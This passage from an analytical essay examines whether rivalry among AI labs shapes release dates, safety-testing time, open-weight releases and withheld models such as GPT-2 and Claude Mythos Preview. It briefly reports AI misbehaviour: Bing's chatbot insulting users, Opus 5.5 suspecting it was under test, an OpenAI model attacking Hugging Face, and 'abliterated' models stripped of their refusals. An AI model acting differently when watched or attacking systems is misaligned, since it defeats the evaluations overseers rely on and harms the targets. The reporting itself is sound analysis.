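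By late December, Google was already moving teams onto new AI prototypes and products ahead of a conference it expected to hold in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) described a New York Times report that the company saw tools like ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business.

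In January, Google told employees to speed up work on a competitor to ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that Bloomberg's sources later said Google had to add generative AI within months to every product with more than a billion users.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, days after Pichai had promised investors a release "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Bard ran on LaMDA, an existing Google model. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, said that trusted testers would get Bard first and the public would get it in the coming weeks.

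This case does well on most of the checks for influence. Google responded after ChatGPT's launch, reports of its internal discussions mention ChatGPT, and it gave up a position its leaders had defended only weeks before. Pichai announced Bard as part of a focus on AI that Google had adopted six years earlier. He later said he was not the one who had used the phrase "code red", but Fortune (2023) points out that he did not deny there had been one.

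Not every company followed. Apple, which earned most of its money from devices, launched no chatbot in those months. Google, by contrast, depended on search advertising, which a chatbot could threaten directly.

ChatGPT therefore probably changed Google's decision as well as its release dates. Without it, Google might have widened access to LaMDA slowly, though nobody can say how slowly.

Going second gave Google little protection from reputational risk, although the risk should have fallen once millions of people were using another company's error-prone chatbot. Google's promotional material for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Google had arranged for trusted testers to look for faults in Bard before its public release, but it had evidently not checked the advertisement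 with the same care.

### Bing and Claude

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023), one day after Google announced Bard. Neither company could have built its product in response to the other's announcement, but either might have chosen its date with the other's plans in mind.

Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft unveils new AI-powered upgrade for Bing search engine with OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023) mentions that it had recently planned to invest billions more. Microsoft also confirmed in March 2023 that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4, which OpenAI was testing before ChatGPT came out. Both the partnership and the underlying model therefore predate ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release showed that a very large number of people wanted to use a chatbot, which gave Microsoft a reason to launch while interest was high.

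Bass (2023) reported that Microsoft wanted to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers in search. At the launch, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the "race starts today" and promised to move fast (Goldman, 2023, *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*). That afternoon, the company held an investor call about its advertising business and the opportunity ahead (Microsoft, 2023, *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call*).

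Microsoft's launch of the new Bing also gave Google reason to worry. Fortune reported that by April, Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk. Google's alarm began before the new Bing existed, so ChatGPT must have caused it initially, but some of the products Google hurried out later in 2023 may have been responses to Microsoft.

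Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group at first. In long conversations, it insulted some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, a change it could make quickly because it ran the service itself.

Anthropic released Claude on 14 March. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) says the company had tested it for the previous few months with partners including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. The release was staged and showed little sign of hurry. Far fewer people used Claude than used ChatGPT or Bing, and its launch caused no comparable embarrassment.

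ChatGPT may nevertheless have affected Anthropic's decision to release Claude at all. Amodei had wanted to avoid starting a race, but by March one was plainly under way, and holding Claude back could no longer prevent it. Anthropic may also have always meant to release Claude once it was ready, which would also fit the months of testing with partners. Without documents from late 2022, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

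Rappler presented Claude that day as a direct competitor to OpenAI's products, and OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day. Both companies had been testing their models for months, so neither release could have caused the other. At most, one company could have moved its launch by a few days to share or reduce the other's publicity.

### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led all other models for 352 days on an index of capability that Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

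Epoch AI counts by model, so some of these changes happened within one company. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini. Globaia, using a later version of the data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead passed from one company to another.

Some of the gaps are also tiny. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026, against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and each score has a margin of error of several points. A slightly different set of benchmarks could have produced another change of leader. Epoch AI says some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

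Several developers improving at a similar pace would keep overtaking each other even if they ignored one another, so frequent changes of leader are not evidence that the companies are hurrying one another. But the figures help explain why a company might feel hurried. If it spends two more months testing a model that would already take first place, there is a good chance that another model will get there first.

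OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported it on 2 December, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. On Epoch AI's index, the two models score 153.4 and 153.8.

OpenAI also released GPT-5.2 soon after an internal alarm about a rival. But it must have done most of the work on the model before Gemini 3 Pro appeared. Google's release could have changed the launch date or what OpenAI's staff worked on next, but it could hardly have led OpenAI to build GPT-5.2.

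### Launches on the same day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour later, according to IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI*. In early September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta released major models in the same week, according to The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026). On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI again released models within hours of each other.

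Some close launches will happen by chance. Suppose two companies each release a model every 60 days on average, on unrelated dates. Count two launches as close if they fall on the same day or up to two days apart, which gives a window of five days. The chance that any one release by the first company is close to a release by the second is

1 − e^(−5/60) ≈ 8%.

The first company makes about six releases a year, so the two companies should release close together about once every two years. They should release on the same day only about once a decade.

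Companies now release models more often than this. Between August 2025 and mid-June 2026, Epoch AI's data include nine Claude models, each released on a different date, and ten dates on which OpenAI released at least one model. The Claude count excludes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations. Two of the nine Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, came out within two days of an OpenAI release. Opus 4.1 was released on 5 August 2025, the same day as OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

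All of these dates are weekdays. If Anthropic had picked its nine dates at random from the weekdays in that period, two or more would have fallen that close to an OpenAI release about 43% of the time, so by this measure there is no sign of clustering.

However, in both matches the releases came on the same day, and chance would produce two or more such matches only about 6% of the time. This looks more like evidence that the companies watch each other's release dates. But choosing what to count after seeing the data makes it easy to find something unusual. The gpt-oss models were also open-weight and did not compete directly with Opus 4.1. Without them, only one same-day match remains, and chance would produce at least one about 30% of the time.

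A developer that often releases models soon after a rival may not be responding to that rival. The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a longer version of the Reuters story, quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models. He said people would bet on OpenAI to release something soon after Anthropic does, and the reverse. At OpenAI's recent pace, a bet that it would release something within 30 days after Anthropic did would win about 60% of the time, even if OpenAI ignored Anthropic.

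That the February launches came less than an hour apart is less surprising than it sounds, because both companies are based in San Francisco and tend to make announcements during the same working hours. With so little time between them, either company could at most have changed the timing of a launch that was nearly ready.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably pay attention to each other's launch dates, given how much they care about being first to list on the stock market. Reuters reports that executives at both companies have pressed their advisers for insight into the other's listing plans. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to go public, and OpenAI announced its own filing a week later.

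On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper versions of its flagship GPT-6 Astra. These launches have several plausible explanations. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, points out that OpenAI often releases cheaper versions of its main models, so these were likely to appear at some point that autumn. Both companies also had customers who wanted to spend less, and both faced cheaper competition from open-weight models. These pressures could have led each company to release a cheaper model without influence from the other.

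Prices are easier to change at short notice than models are. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war. Either company could have reacted to the other that week by lowering a price on the day of the launch, and the release dates would not show it.

No one seems to have published a statistical test of whether frontier models come out closer together than chance would predict, as Qi's preemption model implies they should. A proper test would set the time window in advance, along with a rule for what counts as a release, so that nobody could add minor updates until the dates matched. It would also allow for weekdays, holidays and regular events such as Google's conference in May.

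Comparing products would also help, because if rivalry drives the timing, two coding models should come out close together more often than a coding model and a video generator. Even clear clustering would not show whether companies had brought launches forward or delayed them to coincide with a rival's. Finding that out would require internal calendars showing the original planned dates.

### Whether rivalry shortens safety testing

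Moving a launch by a day does little harm if the company has finished its safety tests. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for those tests from months to days, as summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025).

The report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers of GPT-4 found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months, so a test of a few days could have missed them. City AM reported that one current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless".

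Testers of OpenAI's o3 model said that testing had become less thorough and lacked resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources also said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This is direct testimony that rivalry affected safeguards, but it is anonymous and concerns one company.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made a similar complaint on the record. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR said it had relatively little time to test o3, and less than it had for OpenAI's earlier model o1. METR could speak only for its own access, since OpenAI also ran internal tests.

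OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its written policy for handling severe risks.

Automation could explain part of the change. A computer can run thousands of standard test questions overnight, and OpenAI had far more automated tests in 2025 than for GPT-4. But these tests mostly cover dangers that someone has already thought of. People exploring a new model by hand may find others, but that takes time.

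Six months may also be too demanding a standard to apply to every model. GPT-4 was a large step beyond anything OpenAI had released before, whereas many later models are modest improvements on a predecessor that testers already know well. Comparing models that represent similar advances would be fairer.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, nearly four months later, which also makes it harder to argue that the company simply rushed the model out. Outside testers could in principle have had most of that time. If they had only days, OpenAI may have given them access late or kept changing the model until shortly before launch. Rivalry or poor planning could explain either.

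Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its tests and known risks, but in 2025 Google and OpenAI each released a model without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published the first model card for it about three weeks later, explaining that the early version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

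Neither company blamed its rivals, and both may have run the tests even though the documents were missing. But both explanations depend on how the companies label their own models. If a developer can call a widely available model experimental, it can launch when it wants and finish the documentation later, while outsiders have no way to check what it tested.

Releases had become more frequent by 2026. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI released a new leading model every 44 days on average. To give each one six months of testing, it would have needed to test about four at a time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 12 days later, so it must have tested them at the same time if either had more than a brief evaluation.

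More frequent releases do not necessarily mean weaker tests. Opus 5.5 launched on the same day as a rival's model, and Anthropic said that it had undergone the company's most rigorous alignment testing so far (tests of whether a model behaves as its designers intend) and that outside groups had evaluated it, Nolan reported. It also had safeguards previously reserved for Anthropic's more advanced Fable 5.1, so its stated safeguards were stronger than those of earlier Opus models.

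Longer tests might not have solved the main problem Anthropic reported. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, Opus 5.5 often suspected that it was in a test, and the company acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, another month of the same tests could make the results more precise without making them more accurate.

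Anthropic's description also gives no number of days, so it is hard to compare with the complaints about o3. To find out whether rivalry shortens testing, researchers would need to know when each evaluation began and ended, which testers had access, and whether they tested the final version. They could then compare models launched just after a rival's with models launched in quieter months. Developers could publish those dates in every system card without revealing how their models work.

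## Open-weight releases, which cannot be withdrawn

A developer that rushes out a hosted model can still repair it, as Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot repair the copies other people have downloaded. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that a leak has the same effect, because it also gives the public a working model.

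Published weights also change rivals' choices for as long as copies exist. Other companies can build on the weights, and anyone can remove the safeguards. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of "abliterated" versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which people have modified to remove the model's refusals.

Prices also fall after open-weight releases. DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Any cloud company can host R1, so DeepSeek could not push the price back up by raising its own. In October 2026 the American companies Nvidia and Reflection released open models for businesses, and DeepSeek and MiniMax responded with price cuts, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. DeepSeek and MiniMax had cut prices before, so they might have made these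 cuts anyway.

Finally, a developer can point to weights that are already public and argue that its own release adds little danger.

### The marginal-risk argument

The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) describes a broad consensus that open-weight releases should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the danger they add to what people could already do. If criminals can already get the same help from a search engine or another model, withholding one more model does not make anyone safer.

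Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, an assessor:

1. specifies the threat;
2. works out the existing risk without open models;
3. examines existing defences;
4. presents evidence of the extra risk from releasing the weights;
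5. considers how hard that extra risk would be to defend against;
6. states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models add to risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. More than two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described their extra risk compared with closed models as unclear.

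The main objection to limiting only the risk that each release adds, sometimes called the boiling frog problem, is that many small additions can make a large total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack starts at 1% and that each new open model raises it by 0.2 percentage points. After 20 releases the chance is 5%, even though every developer has followed a rule against adding more than 0.5 points.

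Measuring every release against the original 1% would stop this, since the third model would take the total increase to 0.6 points. Meta takes a similar approach in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, assessing whether a model makes a catastrophe much easier than it would be in a world without frontier AI. But a fixed baseline measures the risk the whole industry has created, so it doesn't show the difference one release makes, as a moving baseline does. Once others have released equally capable models, a developer that holds back gives up the benefits of its release and prevents little or no harm.

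The 2024 proceedings give two possible baselines for judging an open-weight release, closed models and older technologies. An open model is less safe than an equally capable closed one, because the closed model's developer can monitor and ban users. If an assessor compares only capability, one company's hosted release can make another's open-weight release look harmless, even though only the first company can withdraw its model.

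*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier. A developer that stayed a few months behind would never face that level of testing, however dangerous the frontier became. The framework acknowledges that a comparison on release day is not enough, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. It proposes deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

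### The LLaMA leak and Llama 2

Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept spreading.

Others built on LLaMA almost immediately. On 13 March a Stanford team announced Alpaca, which it had made for under $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The team soon closed its public demonstration, partly because of the model's errors, but anyone with LLaMA's weights could repeat the method. In April the start-up Together launched RedPajama, a project to build a fully open equivalent of LLaMA, starting by reconstructing its training data. Together named LLaMA as its target, which makes this a clear case of imitation.

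On 18 July Meta released Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use it commercially. The leak of the first Llama's weights may have led Meta to release the successor more openly. Withholding it would have protected less once the first weights were circulating, and outside developers had shown Meta how much they could do with its models.

However, Meta was already moving towards open releases before the leak. It had published most of its OPT language models in May 2022, and Llama 2's training began in January 2023, according to Meta's documentation. The company also had a commercial motive. In April 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Meta would benefit if the industry standardised on its tools, because it could then use other people's improvements. Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. The leak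 may have brought the commercial licence forward, but no public document shows that it did.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed after both events, so Llama 2 changed what smaller developers could build more than it changed the release policies of Meta's main competitors.

### DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

OpenAI's later decision to publish weights is better documented. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, and Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20%.

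On 31 January, Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He also said that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not the top priority. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model within months, and said the company had been thinking about one for a long time. In July he delayed it for more safety tests, noting that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August. Later that month he told CNBC that without such a release the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models, and that this was one important reason among several for the release.

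Altman's statement names the rival, as the test requires, and goes against OpenAI's interest in appearing to lead. His remark on Reddit came only 11 days after R1. R1 therefore probably made OpenAI treat an idea it already had as more urgent, and may have changed whether it acted on the idea at all. The White House also encouraged open-weight models, as a way to spread American technology, in the AI Action Plan it published on 23 July, but OpenAI had announced its own plan almost four months earlier.

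OpenAI followed DeepSeek in releasing an open-weight model, but one well below its best. The model, gpt-oss-120b, scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's capability index, while GPT-5, the closed model OpenAI launched two days later, scores 150.0. Releasing the weaker model limited both the risk and the loss of OpenAI's own sales.

OpenAI also relied on the marginal-risk argument. It fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks, then concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing open or closed ones. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard changes with every release and that no outside body oversaw the decision. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba "followed" within weeks with similarly capable open models but did not publish comparable evaluations.

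The dates are evidence against a release cascade, though that sequence looks like one. Alibaba had published a Qwen model that scores 145.8 on the same index on 25 July, before gpt-oss came out, and both Chinese companies were already releasing open models regularly. OpenAI's evaluation evidently did not persuade them to publish similar evaluations, so in this small way careful practice failed to spread.

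The reaction to R1 within China is better evidence of imitation. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long defended closed models. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would open its next Ernie series, and Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much openness helps adoption. Alibaba, by contrast, had published Qwen weights since 2023, before R1. Chinese developers also shared a commercial reason to publish weights, since foreign customers who would not send data to a Chinese company's servers could run the model on their own servers. Understanding AI found that some organisations still avoided Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons.

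### Meta turns back, partly

By 2026 Meta had moved away from openness and then partly back. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company must be careful about what it open-sources, a change of tone reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights, a break from its practice with the Llama models.

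Muse Spark also made Meta competitive with the leading developers again. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model and its first without open weights* reported that it scored 52 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 18 for the larger of the two Llama 4 models Meta had released a year earlier. The Decoder pointed to Meta's need to start earning back its enormous spending as a reason for withholding the weights. *Life After Llama* traces the change to a reorganisation in which Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer.

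Safety may have contributed to Meta's decision not to release Muse Spark openly, but Meta's documents don't show that it was decisive. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta's app. An open release would have faced a harder test, because Meta's framework requires evaluators to consider attackers who retrain the model.

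On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model that runs on a single graphics card. Mark Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay for lower barriers to open models in the United States, so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* named Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivals to the top American systems. Earlier that month the Trump administration had told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, so government policy was also making an open release easier.

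Meta unveiled its closed Wonder models on 12 October and published the weights of Muse Spark Open on the 15th, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. He also wanted the centre of open development to stay in the United States. The French company Mistral, which also aims to challenge the Chinese lead, released the trillion-parameter model Large 4.

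Chinese competition is a plausible reason for Meta's partial return to open weights, and its executives cited it. But Meta faced the same competition in April, when it kept Muse Spark closed. By October it also had a stronger model to sell, so it had less to lose by giving the older one away.

### When opening a model pays

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, offer a formal explanation of why trailing developers open their models and leaders do not. Each of n developers chooses a_i, which is 1 if it opens its model and 0 if it keeps it closed. Developer i ends up at position

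μ_i = d_i + δ_i a_i + Σ Δ_ji a_j,

where d_i is the position it would reach with every model closed, δ_i is what it gains from outside contributors and a better reputation if it opens, and Δ_ji is what it gains if rival j opens. The sum covers all its rivals. Each developer wants to be as far as possible ahead of its best rival, or as little as possible behind, so its payoff is its own position minus the highest position among the others.

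A developer should therefore open its model if it gains more from doing so than its best rival does. A company far behind may gain a lot from outside help while teaching the leader almost nothing, so it has a reason to open even when everyone else is closed. A leader just ahead of a strong rival has a reason to stay closed. This roughly fits Meta's behaviour, although Meta also had the financial reasons described above.

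Mladenovic and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if developers can open a model partly, for instance by publishing the weights but not the training data. If developers must choose between fully open and fully closed, the paper gives conditions under which an equilibrium exists but doesn't guarantee one. The researchers also argue that finding an equilibrium in which at least one developer opens its model can be computationally very hard when there are many developers, though with five there are only 32 combinations of open and closed to check.

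This model cannot produce a release cascade with only two developers, because each compares its own gain with its rival's, and neither gain depends on what the other developer has done. With three or more developers, one release can affect another developer's choice, but only by changing the rivals' positions.

Suppose A, B and C start at 100, 97 and 95. C would gain 4 by opening its weights, but A, its best rival, would gain 6 and B would gain 1, so C stays closed. B then opens, gaining 8 and giving each rival 1, which puts B at 105 and A at 101. If C now opened, A would rise to 107 and B to 106. C's best rival would be at 107 instead of 105, and that rise of 2 is less than C's own gain of 4, so opening is worthwhile. This chain requires B to overtake A by opening, which is uncommon in an industry where the best open models trail the closed ones.

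The model leaves out most of the mechanisms in the two sequences above. It has no prices or customers, and no harm from misuse, so a rival's release cannot make a developer's own release look less risky. Its developers choose once and know every gain in advance, so it makes no difference whether they can reverse the choice. It also assumes that only the distance to the best rival matters, but a company like Meta can profit from a cheap, widely used AI model without leading. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest adding both uncertainty about the gains and public statements that partly commit a developer.

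They also measure social benefit as total scientific progress, and state conditions under which developers' selfish choices maximise it. Those conditions don't follow from their definition. If sharing never sets anyone back, total progress is highest when every developer opens its models, so any closed model reduces it, though this doesn't establish whether opening them is safe.

### How far behind open models are

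Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at about three months.

Other measures show a longer gap between open and closed models. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of cyber skills, was six to seven months behind closed models. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

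How far open models lag also depends on what counts as catching up. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found in June that the open model GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag is little help in predicting when an open model will reach that score.

Over a longer period, the gap between open and closed models has narrowed unevenly. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by four months, though *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that R1 did not fully catch up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding that customers pay Anthropic for. The claim about R1 is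 too strong, since Understanding AI describes Chinese companies rushing to put it into products, but the newer models seem to compete for a larger share of real work.

### What restraint is worth when open models are close behind

The short lag has benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly and repeat one another's tests, which they cannot reliably do with a hosted model that its developer keeps changing. Customers gain cheaper alternatives, and three or four companies don't get to decide how everyone may use AI. Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. After an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model, because restrictions on closed models limit their use for cybersecurity work.

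Attackers can use the same models. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The model did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

If open developers progress independently, a closed developer that withholds a dangerous ability for a year keeps it from the public only until an open model catches up. If open models lag by four months, the last eight months of restraint achieve little. But open developers partly depend on closed ones, because they distill closed models and learn from them what is possible. If each month of delay at the frontier held open developers back by half a month, the open model would arrive after eight months instead of four (4 + 8/2 = 8).

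Nobody has measured well how much the progress of open models depends on closed developers' releases. If open models would catch up within a few months regardless, a closed developer should use that time to help defenders prepare, but if they depend on closed releases, a longer delay could slow them down too. Even four months is enough to fix many known software faults, though not to replace old equipment that nobody maintains.

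A small lag between closed and open models can also make a developer less willing to delay a release. If it expects an open model to take its customers before a six-month delay ends, waiting would lose sales without preventing much harm. It can still limit the damage by releasing a hosted model instead of publishing the weights, because its rivals' open models may lack the skill that worried it. *Beyond the Binary* finds large differences in safety practice among open-weight developers and no common standard, so a closed developer cannot assume that the next open model will have been tested.

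## Models held back: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Withholding a model gives developers only limited time, and two cases show how they have used it. In 2019 OpenAI took nine months to release its language model GPT-2 in full because it feared misuse. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

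### GPT-2, released in steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the model. Those concerns included fake news, impersonation and automated spam.

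At first OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, 8% of the full model's 1,558 million. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, a plan to publish larger and larger versions, according to MIT Technology Review. It released a version about a quarter of the full size that spring and one about half the size in August. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model. OpenAI said in August that it expected to publish the full model within a few months, but that it might change this plan because of a partner's findings or misuse of the half-size version.

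OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but it could not have withdrawn the models it had already released, because their weights were public. It had also described its method in a paper, so anyone with enough computing power could try to rebuild the full model.

Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish the result. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. He still doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous, but he thought a later model might be, and he didn't want to make it normal for individuals to override a developer's caution. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original.

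Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 on 22 August. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000 and argued that many others could do the same. OpenAI said that month that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. As in the unilateralist's curse, only one group had to decide that publishing was a good idea for a copy to become public.

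OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. It acknowledged that other developers had already released larger language models, but said it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the precautions worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

In its report on the process, OpenAI judged both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI named two teams that had taken a similar approach by August 2019, one at Hugging Face and one at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. But in September, Salesforce released CTRL, a text generator slightly larger than GPT-2, in full from the start.

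Leahy's decision is unusually good evidence that one developer's restraint can influence another, because he announced the opposite plan and then publicly explained why he changed it. But he had no customers to lose, and the other two teams mainly did research or gave their tools away, so all three risked much less by waiting than a company that sells access to its models.

OpenAI staged the release of its next model, GPT-3, by user group instead of model size. In 2020 it kept the weights and offered access through its own servers, first to a limited group and later to the general public. This meant OpenAI could now withdraw access it had already granted, as well as stop extending it.

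### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic also staged access by user group. Its staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card, as quoted by the forum user joanv. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could work out how to exploit many of them without human help. Anthropic wanted the organisations responsible for important software to find and fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. The launch partners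 also included Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, which all compete with Anthropic in AI, so some of its rivals could try the model before the public could.

By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Fixing the flaws takes longer than finding them.

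The evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos than for GPT-2. Thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI had acted from general caution about a technology whose effects it did not know. Anthropic could cite specific flaws, some decades old, that the software's maintainers had since fixed. Thezvi also argues that exaggerating the danger would have backfired quickly, because some of the world's largest technology and security companies were using the model.

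In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus describes the Mythos announcement as a repeat of GPT-2's in 2019, and thinks both used fear to attract attention. Several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 tended to come close to product launches or fundraising, but concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned this. Such warnings can be good publicity even when the model is dangerous.

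Anthropic may have had other reasons to limit access. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, which relays a Bloomberg article in Ukrainian, describes Mythos as large and expensive to run when Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. Limiting access also made it harder for Chinese companies to distil the model. If Anthropic could not have served everyone anyway, it gave up less by holding the model back. A rival that suspected this would have less reason to take the decision as a sign that the model was dangerous.

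### What the delay cost, and how soon rivals caught up

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and AWS (2026) said it was available only to a small group that already had Mythos Preview.

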